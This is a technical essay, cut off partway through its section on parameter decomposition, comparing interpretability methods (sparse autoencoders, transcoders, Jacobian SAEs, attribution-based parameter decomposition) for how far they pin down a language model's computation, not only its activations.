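# Requiring decompositions to explain a network's computation, not only its activations

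## What a decomposition is, and why matching activations leaves many

A decomposition splits a neural network's activations or weights into parts that people can study separately. The weights are the numbers that the network learns in training and then keeps. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in matrices. The activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a long vector of activations called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the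 output. The entries between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Researchers first hoped to use neurons as the parts of a network, since they look like natural units. Neurons mostly don't work as parts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers then turned to parts that a second model learns from the network's activations.

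Many different decompositions reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so explaining how the network works requires some reason to prefer one of them. An activation-only criterion measures how accurately and sparsely a decomposition reconstructs activations, while a computation-level criterion also measures how the parts produce one another or the output. The evidence is that activation-only criteria leave a fairly wide range of decompositions, which gives computation-level criteria room to narrow that range.

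### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

The standard activation-only method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the latent fires on a given input, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction when it fires. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

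f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists the firing strengths of the latents, most of them zero, σ is the function that keeps them non-negative and sparse, E and D hold the encoder and decoder vectors, b and c are constant offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has far more latents than x has entries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, use 8,192 latents for activations with 512 entries. Training minimises

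L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalises inputs on which many latents fire, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against reconstruction. In the older design, S is the L1 norm, the sum of the firing strengths. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest firing strengths on each input, so their objective is the reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

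Neither version's loss includes the weights that produced x or the weights of the next layer, which reads x. You could replace everything downstream with a different network and the loss would not change. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* criticizes SAEs and related methods for treating each layer's parameters as a black box.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one per combination, and use a single "blue square" latent.

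If the six underlying directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but their L1 penalties differ. With six latents, two fire at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. With nine, one fires at strength √2, because decoder vectors have unit length and the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the nine-latent dictionary, while a top-k rule with k = 2 does not distinguish between them.

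Suppose the next layer has a neuron that responds to blue things of any shape. The six-latent dictionary describes this simply, with the "blue" latent driving the neuron. The nine-latent dictionary has three separate latents that each drive it by the same amount, but doesn't show that they do so for the same reason. If the neuron instead has a threshold and fires only on blue squares, the nine-latent dictionary gives the simpler description. The activations being decomposed are identical in both cases, so no test based only on them can determine which dictionary matches the network.

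*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same distinction between features of the activations, which explain the statistics of the activation space, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The argument shows that the two can differ, but not that they usually do. In the discussion under the essay, a comment calling the argument suggestive but not conclusive met with ready agreement.

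### The admissible set, and how to gauge it

The admissible set of a list of criteria is the set of all decompositions that meet every criterion within a stated tolerance. For SAEs of a given dictionary size, there are two criteria, an average reconstruction error of at most ε and an average of at most k active latents per input.

The tolerance matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction makes the network's predictions worse. The eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied on GPT-2 Small score between 91.5% and 98.0% on a scale where 100% means the predictions get no worse and 0% means they are as bad as when the activations are replaced with zeros. A tolerance of zero would reject all eight. A looser tolerance accepts more decompositions, so a claim about how many qualify means little without a stated tolerance.

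Nobody can list the admissible set for a real language model. There are four ways to get at its size.

One approach is to look for transformations that leave the score unchanged, such as shuffling the latents. A dictionary with F latents has F! orderings, all with the same loss, and researchers reasonably count them as one decomposition. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity (which sets negative values to zero) also have a continuous symmetry, in which you multiply a latent's input by some positive number and divide its output by the same number. Fixing the decoder vectors at unit length removes this symmetry. Transformations that mix latents are the problem, because they change what the parts are.

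If the network is small enough, or the parts come from a finite list, researchers can check every candidate and count the ones that pass. This gives an actual number, but no direct evidence about large models.

The usual way to check whether more than one decomposition of a language model meets the criteria is to repeat the training with different random seeds. If two runs score equally well but produce different decompositions, more than one meets the criteria. If the runs agree, others may still exist, because the runs may share a bias unrelated to the criteria. Paulo and Belrose give an example. Other researchers had matched latents between SAEs on adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed.

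Finally, one can enlarge the dictionary. If there were a single right list of parts, a big enough dictionary should contain it, and enlarging the dictionary further should add no new parts.

Adding a criterion while keeping the old tolerances can only shrink the set of admissible decompositions or leave it unchanged, since anything that meets the longer list of criteria also meets the shorter one. The Jacobian penalty adds such a criterion to SAE training, that each output latent of a layer depend on few input latents. But an extra penalty often makes reconstruction somewhat worse, and a researcher who accepts this has loosened the old criterion while adding a new one, so the set may not shrink. End-to-end SAEs fall between matching activations and explaining computation. Their training compares the network's output with and without the reconstruction in place, which tests the latents' joint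 effect on the output but not how one latent produces another.

Some methods decompose something other than activations. A transcoder imitates the function that an MLP layer computes, and parameter decomposition splits the weights. A set of weight components is not a candidate SAE, so neither admissible set contains the other, and we can't say how much smaller one is without a common measure. One option is the share of parts that recur between training runs. This comparison needs care because a cosine similarity of 0.7 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way) is much less likely to arise by chance between vectors with a million entries than between vectors with 512. Another option is to translate everything into activation space, which Goodfire says its weight components allow.

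### How far training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

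By that rule, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, nine in all, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to predict where the latent would fire.

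The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It also fell with larger k, as you would expect if a weaker sparsity constraint allows more solutions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the largest version of this experiment, using 96 top-k SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a decoder vector with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They labelled a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared about 75% of the time. This much higher figure doesn't conflict with the 42%, because the matching rule is laxer (it ignores the encoder) and the model, layer and dictionary size all differ.

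The same team varied the type of SAE. Explained variance here is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
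| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The top row is the best available objection to the claim that activation-only criteria leave many decompositions, because SAEs with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable latents. But they reconstruct worse than top-k SAEs at similar sparsity, so they don't meet the tolerance that the top-k SAEs meet. Stable latents also don't necessarily match the network's computation. In the colours-and-shapes example, the L1 penalty would favour the nine combined latents on every seed, even if the next layer used only colour.

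Lim and colleagues raised k further, on Pythia 70M with three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and only 3% at k = 256. The drop may be partly because allowing 256 active latents for a vector with 512 entries barely enforces sparsity. I wouldn't rely on the 3% figure, because most latents at that setting had nearly stopped firing, though even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

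The same experiment also provides a check on the cosine rule. Matched latents at k = 64 and k = 128 fired on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches showed almost no correlation.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss having many local optima, so there may still be one best answer that most runs fail to reach. More training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

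*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem with conditions under which an SAE trained on a fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. The two runs must share an objective, the data must suffice to estimate that objective, and the optimiser must approach its minimum. The last condition, identifiability, is that all minimisers of the objective have the same latents, up to reordering. This assumes that the best-scoring decompositions are all the same, which more data or a better optimiser cannot make true.

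Their experiments show that two SAEs can both reconstruct activations well and still share few latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Yet for one top-k variant, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for a shared latent at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Some of this mismatch would presumably also appear between two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens.

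Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable latents does little harm. Even when they deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones firing less often, reconstruction and next-token prediction worsened much less than when they deleted the stable ones. The decoder vectors of unstable latents are also concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace that is largely the same from seed to seed, so different runs seem to learn different directions within a shared subspace.

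A synthetic test shows that this mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions on nearly every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs still recovered shared structure at the level of the subspace. A plane has infinitely many pairs of axes, and the SAE objective does little to determine which pair is used. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

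### Larger dictionaries

Enlarging the dictionary doesn't single out one decomposition either. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units can be split into smaller ones. They tested GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for completeness and atomicity.

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger SAE. If a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE, adding it tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such novel latents relative to the one with 768. Adding latents above the threshold tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already captured their information, so they had to replace their counterparts instead. Some of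 these replacements are cases of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad one. For example, a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) is replaced by separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII. Other latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. One such "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder vectors. It split the latent for Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that made up an original latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the original out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

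The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so it accounted for the latents only partly. A latent that can be decomposed may also still be the right unit. For example, the network might look up facts about Einstein with a single neuron that responds to him and to no other German scientist. But the experiment does show that the decomposition changes with the dictionary size, and that reconstruction gives no reason to stop at one size, since the error kept falling up to 98,304 latents.

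### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good score requires any learned computation in the network. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these random versions kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), while others randomised those too. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

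The latents were scored by automated interpretability, in which a language model describes what a latent responds to, then uses the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider on small models.

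The latents themselves did differ. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests something more abstract, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture learned features in trained models. They attribute the scores to the sparse structure already present in text, which random layers may preserve or even sharpen. An SAE can then find that structure even if the network has learned nothing.

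Agreement between seeds does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though automated descriptions could still score well. Agreement therefore reflects something about training that the usual scores do not. But it is still a property of the activations, and two SAEs can agree on every latent without using any information about what the next layer does.

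## Sparse connections between activations: transcoders and Jacobian penalties

Even if you train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, it is hard to work out which input latents drive which output latents in general. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an SAE latent is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so even a single connection between two latents runs through a large part of the layer. You can measure the connection on one input, and might find that a latent for Polish surnames drives some output latent. But this doesn't tell you whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires without driving it.

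Two methods include the MLP layer's computation in the training loss. Transcoders replace the layer with a sparse approximation whose connections researchers can read from its weights. The Jacobian SAE method keeps the original layer and trains SAEs on its inputs and outputs so that there are few connections between the input and output latents.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the architecture of an SAE but a different target. It takes the vector x that enters an MLP layer and computes

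z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

where z lists the firing strengths of the latents. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term is the same L1 penalty as in the SAE loss. The only change is that the reconstruction target is the layer's output, MLP(x), instead of x. The encoder vectors therefore read from the layer's input, and the decoder vectors write to its output.

The new target seems to do little harm to prediction or interpretability. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the transcoders harmed next-token prediction no more than SAEs on the layer's output did, and often less. The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have held the SAEs back. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, they judged 41 of the transcoder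 latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable.

### How the influence of one latent on another factors

The main advantage of transcoders is that a connection between latents in different layers splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. Take latent i in one layer's transcoder, with decoder vector dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer's transcoder, with encoder vector eⱼ and offset bⱼ. Latent j fires with strength

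ReLU(eⱼ·r + bⱼ)

where r is the residual stream as it enters the later MLP layer. If latent j is active, the ReLU leaves its argument unchanged. The vector r is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so eⱼ·r is a sum too, and the earlier MLP layer contributes eⱼ·MLP(x) to it. Now replace MLP(x) with the transcoder's output, which is a sum of decoder vectors weighted by firing strengths, plus a constant. The contribution of latent i is then

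zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The firing strength zᵢ(x) depends on the input, but the product dᵢ·eⱼ is fixed after training. If the product is 0.5 and latent i fires at strength 4, latent i adds 2 to the pre-activation of latent j. With SAEs on either side of the real MLP layer, the connection between two latents also changes with the input, because the derivative of one with respect to the other depends on the slope of the layer's nonlinearity at that input.

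Replacing dᵢ with token embeddings in the same product shows which tokens directly excite a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues used these products to guess what latents respond to without looking at any text that made them fire. They traced one latent back to an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations. They then checked the text and found that it does.

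The factorisation holds only while latent j is active, and only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the layer well. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern as given when tracing influence between tokens, and don't explain how the network computes it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each MLP layer, also multiplies all the contributions to latent j by a common factor that varies with the input. A large product doesn't show that the network uses a connection, since the two latents might never be active together.

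### What the transcoder loss rules out

The coloured shapes from the previous section show what the new target adds. Suppose the MLP layer writes a vector v whenever the input is blue, whatever its shape. Latents that respond to shapes would raise the transcoder's sparsity penalty without improving its output. Now suppose the layer writes v only for blue squares. Separate "blue" and "square" latents that each write half of v would fail, because they would also write half of v for a blue circle. The transcoder needs a "blue square" latent, which it can compute as ReLU(blue + square − 1), where blue and square are each 1 or 0.

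The loss still permits feature splitting. In the layer that responds to anything blue, you can replace the "blue" latent with three latents, one for each shape, that all write v. Exactly one of them fires on any blue input, at the same strength as before, so the loss is the same.

A transcoder also excludes some latents that an SAE on the layer's output allows, because each transcoder latent must be computed from the layer's input by a single linear read and threshold. Suppose the layer writes a vector v for things that are blue or square but not both. The output SAE can have one latent for v. A transcoder latent that fires for blue alone and for square alone must also fire for both together, because the two contributions add up. The transcoder therefore needs two latents, ReLU(blue − square) and ReLU(square − blue), which both write v.

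This restriction keeps each latent close to the kind of step an MLP layer can perform, since a neuron is also a linear read followed by a nonlinearity. An MLP layer with ReLU neurons is already a transcoder with zero error if you take its neurons as the latents. Its only flaw is that too many neurons fire. Training therefore has to replace the layer's actual parts with others that produce the same outputs more sparsely, and any function that agrees with the layer on the training data is acceptable.

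For instance, suppose the layer reads only colour, but in the training text everything blue is square and everything square is blue. Latents that read "blue", "square" or half of each then give the same output on every training input. If training happens to produce the "square" latent, the fixed products will show connections from earlier latents that detect squares, though the network has no such connections.

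Olah (2025) describes this as a problem of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting, where different algorithms give the same result. He illustrates it with a toy model in which a transcoder memorises. He suggests that it might help to use "Jacobian matching", which trains the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This would work in the example above, because the layer's derivative along the "square" direction is zero, and only the latent that reads "blue" alone also has a zero derivative in that direction.

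Cross-layer transcoders, which *Circuit Tracing* uses to build a "replacement model" for an 18-layer language model, can fail in another way. Their latents can write to the outputs of several later layers. If one MLP layer computes p and the next computes q from p, a single early latent can write both, which uses one fewer latent but hides the step from p to q. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit.

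### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, don't replace the MLP layer, so their method can't swap its mechanism for another one. They train two top-k SAEs together, one on the layer's input x and one on its output y. They then write the layer as a function from input latents to output latents:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

Reading from right to left, τ_k keeps the k largest input latents, d_x is the decoder of the input SAE, f is the network's own MLP layer, and e_y is the encoder of the output SAE, including its top-k step. The Jacobian J of this function has one entry for each pair of latents. Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes as you change input latent j slightly, so you can think of each nonzero entry as an edge in a circuit. The loss is

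L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty on the Jacobian, which favors a few large entries and many near zero. When λ = 0, the two SAEs train independently, as ordinary SAEs do.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. Almost all of them are zero, though. An output latent outside the top k stays at zero under a small enough change, so its derivatives vanish. On the input side, τ_k does the work. It changes nothing when the network runs, because at most k input latents are on anyway, but it sets the derivatives with respect to all the others to zero. That leaves at most k × k entries, or 1,024 for k = 32, and dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over them. For these entries, the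 chain rule gives

J = E_y W₂ · diag(φ′(h)) · W₁ D_x

W₁ and W₂ are the MLP layer's two weight matrices, φ′(h) contains the slopes of its nonlinearity at the neurons' current inputs h, and E_y and D_x contain only the encoder and decoder vectors of active latents. Computing the Jacobian takes little extra time. On Pythia 70M, training a Jacobian pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, or about 66 for two.

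The penalty would be useless if latents could have any scale, because doubling the input latents and halving their decoder vectors would halve every entry of J without changing the reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling all decoder vectors to length 1 after every training step. With this constraint, the penalty makes the Jacobian much sparser and the reconstruction only slightly worse.

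The method covers one MLP layer at a time. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) extended it to include the residual connection around the MLP layer. To do so, they had to replace layer normalisation, which makes every entry of a vector depend on all the others, with a function that acts on each entry separately. They report that Jacobian SAEs can't be trained effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes an attention layer.

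### The case of a linear layer

The easiest case for working out how much the Jacobian penalty narrows the choice of dictionaries is a linear layer, y = Wx. Farnik and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the derivation below is not from the literature, but it needs only their definitions.

Let W be invertible, and take any input dictionary D_x with encoder E_x. Use W·D_x as the output dictionary and E_x·W⁻¹ as the output encoder. Over the active latents, the Jacobian is

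J = (E_x W⁻¹) W D_x = E_x D_x

The network's weights have cancelled out. If the input encoder recovers each latent's strength without interference from the other active latents, E_x D_x has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each active input latent has exactly one edge. The output dictionary is also as sparse as the input dictionary, because if x is approximately D_x s for a sparse s, then y is approximately (W D_x)s. All of this holds for any choice of D_x.

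For example, suppose W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Input dictionary A contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and input dictionary B contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The input x = (3, 1) has latents 3 and 1 in A, and 2.6 and 1.8 in B. We get the two output dictionaries by multiplying the vectors in A and B by W and rescaling them to length 1. The four pairings of an input dictionary with an output dictionary give the following Jacobians.

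| Input dictionary | Output dictionary | Edges | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W·A | 2 | 3.00 |
| B | W·B | 2 | 3.15 |
| A | W·B | 4 | 4.41 |
| B | W·A | 4 | 4.20 |

Counting edges rules out the mismatched pairs but doesn't favor A over B. Suppose there were 100 acceptable input dictionaries, and 100 acceptable output dictionaries that each matched a different one of them. Reconstruction alone would allow 10,000 pairs. The edge count would cut this to 100 pairs, but all 100 input dictionaries would remain.

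The L1 sum differs slightly between the matched pairs because W stretches some directions more than others. If W were a rotation, the sums would be equal. This difference can make the penalty favour the wrong dictionary. Consider the earlier example of a layer that writes v for anything blue. On a blue square, the output latent for v has derivative 1 with respect to a "blue" latent. Its derivative with respect to a "blue square" latent is only 1/√2, about 0.71, because that latent's decoder vector lies halfway between the blue and square directions. Each dictionary has one edge on this input, so the penalty is lower for "blue square", even though the layer ignores shape. Over the whole dataset, the combined latents need three edges to v instead of one, but the penalty applies to one input at a time and doesn't count the extra edges.

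Transcoders have the same limitation. For a linear layer W, any input dictionary with encoder E_x and decoder D_x becomes a transcoder when its decoder is replaced with W·D_x. Skip transcoders, a variant in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), add a linear map from input to output alongside the latents. For a linear layer, this map can compute the entire output, so the transcoder needs no latents.

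So only the nonlinearity can meaningfully narrow the choice of input dictionary. Suppose the layer applies a ReLU to each coordinate of x. Dictionary B represents x = (2.2, −0.4) with latents of strength 1 and 2, and the output is (2.2, 0). The only nonzero coordinate equals 0.6 times one latent plus 0.8 times the other, so the output depends on both latents no matter how you decompose it. With a dictionary along the axes, it depends on only one. A nonlinear layer behaves like different linear maps on different inputs, and a single output dictionary has to work for all of them, which is easier with some input dictionaries than with others.

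Farnik and colleagues' data roughly show how far real layers are from linear. If a layer were linear, the Jacobian entry for a given pair of latents would be the same on every token where both are active. In Pythia 410M, these entries had an average standard deviation of about 0.0009, against an average size of 0.0019. In Pythia 70M, the figures were 0.004 and 0.013. Most pairs occurred on only a handful of tokens, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios. But the entries clearly vary, so the penalty can favour some input dictionaries over others.

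They also found that as λ grows, reconstruction gets worse almost entirely in the output SAE, and they leave the reason to future work. We would expect this if the penalty mostly changes the output dictionary to fit the input dictionary.

### When a derivative misses a dependence

A derivative describes only small changes. Let u be the strength of "blue" plus the strength of "square", and suppose two neurons compute

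ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(u − 2)

This is 0 until u reaches 1, rises to 1 at u = 2 and stays there. On an input with blue at 2 and square at 1, u is 3 and the output is 1. Lowering blue to 1.9 doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian shows no edge. But if you remove blue, u falls to 1 and the output falls to 0.

Farnik and colleagues agree that a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee sparse computation, but argue that exceptions are rare because f_s is mostly linear. They took 10 million pairs of active latents in one layer of Pythia 410M, subtracted 1 from the input latent (the median strength was 2.5) and measured the change in the output latent. The Jacobian predicted the size of this change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. When they examined 10,000 of these relationships over a wider range, 88% were linear, 10% were zero up to a threshold and linear above it, and 2%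 were neither.

Here "linear" means that one output latent responds linearly to one input latent while the other input latents stay fixed. The slope can still differ between inputs, so the result doesn't mean that real MLP layers fall under the linear case above. Still, the closer a layer is to linear, the better the Jacobian measures dependence, but the less it helps in choosing an input dictionary.

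The 97.7% figure is also less reassuring for whole interventions than for single pairs. Changing one input latent can affect up to 32 active output latents, so if failures were independent, about half of such changes would involve at least one failure. The test covers only output latents that were already on, so it misses any that the change would switch on.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this switching in public top-k SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li then used derivatives to predict the new firing strengths, scaling the error so that an exact prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. On one pair of SAEs, the median error was 0.74 when the set of active latents was held fixed, and 0.12 when Li reapplied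 the top-k rule to the predicted values. The derivatives were therefore fairly accurate, and most of the error came from holding the set of active latents fixed.

These SAEs were on the residual stream, with both attention and an MLP layer between them, so the numbers don't carry over to Jacobian SAEs. But Jacobian SAEs also use top-k, and their derivatives are computed with the selection held fixed, as they were here.

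The switching may come more from the SAE than from the network. For a pair of SAEs that use ReLU instead of top-k, Li found an error of only 0.075 with the active set held fixed. Li also wrote the predicted firing strengths back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. Predictions with a fixed active set forecast the change in the model's output better than those without one, with an error of 0.146 against 0.285. When latents enter and leave the top k, the decoded change is larger than the change in the network's own activations, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess.

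### Whether the two methods can be compared

Farnik and colleagues think that transcoders and Jacobian SAEs address fundamentally different questions. A transcoder latent indicates that the MLP layer does some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which few input latents were used to compute an output latent. They know of no meaningful way to compare the two quantitatively yet, and think this would first require much more general automated methods for judging explanations of MLP circuits. That seems right for interpretability scores, but one could still check each method for agreement between training seeds, or delete the connections it rates as unimportant and measure the effect on the network's output.

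The two approaches can also be combined. The LessWrong forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes cross-layer transcoders in which each latent depends on only a few earlier latents, and calls the preliminary results "moderately encouraging". To save memory, the method first runs the transcoder with dense connections to select which latents may fire, then uses the sparse connections only to compute how strongly they fire. The sparse circuit therefore doesn't fully explain why those latents were selected.

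## Splitting the weights: faithfulness, minimality and simplicity

Unlike transcoders and Jacobian SAEs, parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights. All of the network's weights, written in one long list, form a vector. Each parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components have to add up to the network's weight vector.

Researchers have built three versions of the method. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tried it on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which randomly ablates components during training, meaning it removes them or scales them down. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and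 applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The aims changed little between versions, but each version tests them more directly during training than the one before.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Let θ be the network's weights and P₁ to P_C the components. All three methods aim for

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The APD and SPD papers call this property faithfulness. The VPD paper calls it parameter faithfulness, to distinguish it from mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the parts reflect how the network computes. Components can add up to the right weights without reflecting the computation at all. Other researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour. Braun and colleagues point out that this is a weaker condition than parameter faithfulness, because networks with different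 weights can behave alike.

Parameter faithfulness barely narrows the choice of components. The undivided network satisfies it, with P₁ = θ as the only component. Any list of vectors also satisfies it once you add a vector equal to θ minus their sum.

Consider a network that consists of a single 2-by-2 matrix, the identity, which returns its input unchanged. With a semicolon between rows, I = [1 0; 0 1]. The standard split has one part for each coordinate:

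[1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

Another split uses the perpendicular unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and each part passes on the portion of the input that lies along one of them:

[0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] + [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36]

This also sums to I, and there is a split like it for every angle of rotation. Only further demands can separate them.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Minimality is the demand that the network need as few components as possible on any one input. APD estimates this need from gradients. Removing P_c changes the weights by −P_c, so to a first approximation each output changes by the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, times −P_c. The attribution of a component is the root mean square of these changes over the d outputs:

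A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)² )

APD keeps the k components with the largest attributions, averaged so that some inputs in a batch can use more than others. It adds the chosen components into a new weight vector κ(x), and runs the network with κ(x) alone. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_faithfulness = ‖θ − Σ P_c‖²

L_minimality = D( f(x|θ), f(x|κ(x)) )

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ

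Here f(x|θ) is the network's output on x with weights θ, and D measures the distance between two outputs. The last sum runs over the singular values λ of every matrix in every active component. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its independent directions, and the rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. For p below 1, the sum is a smooth stand-in for the rank.

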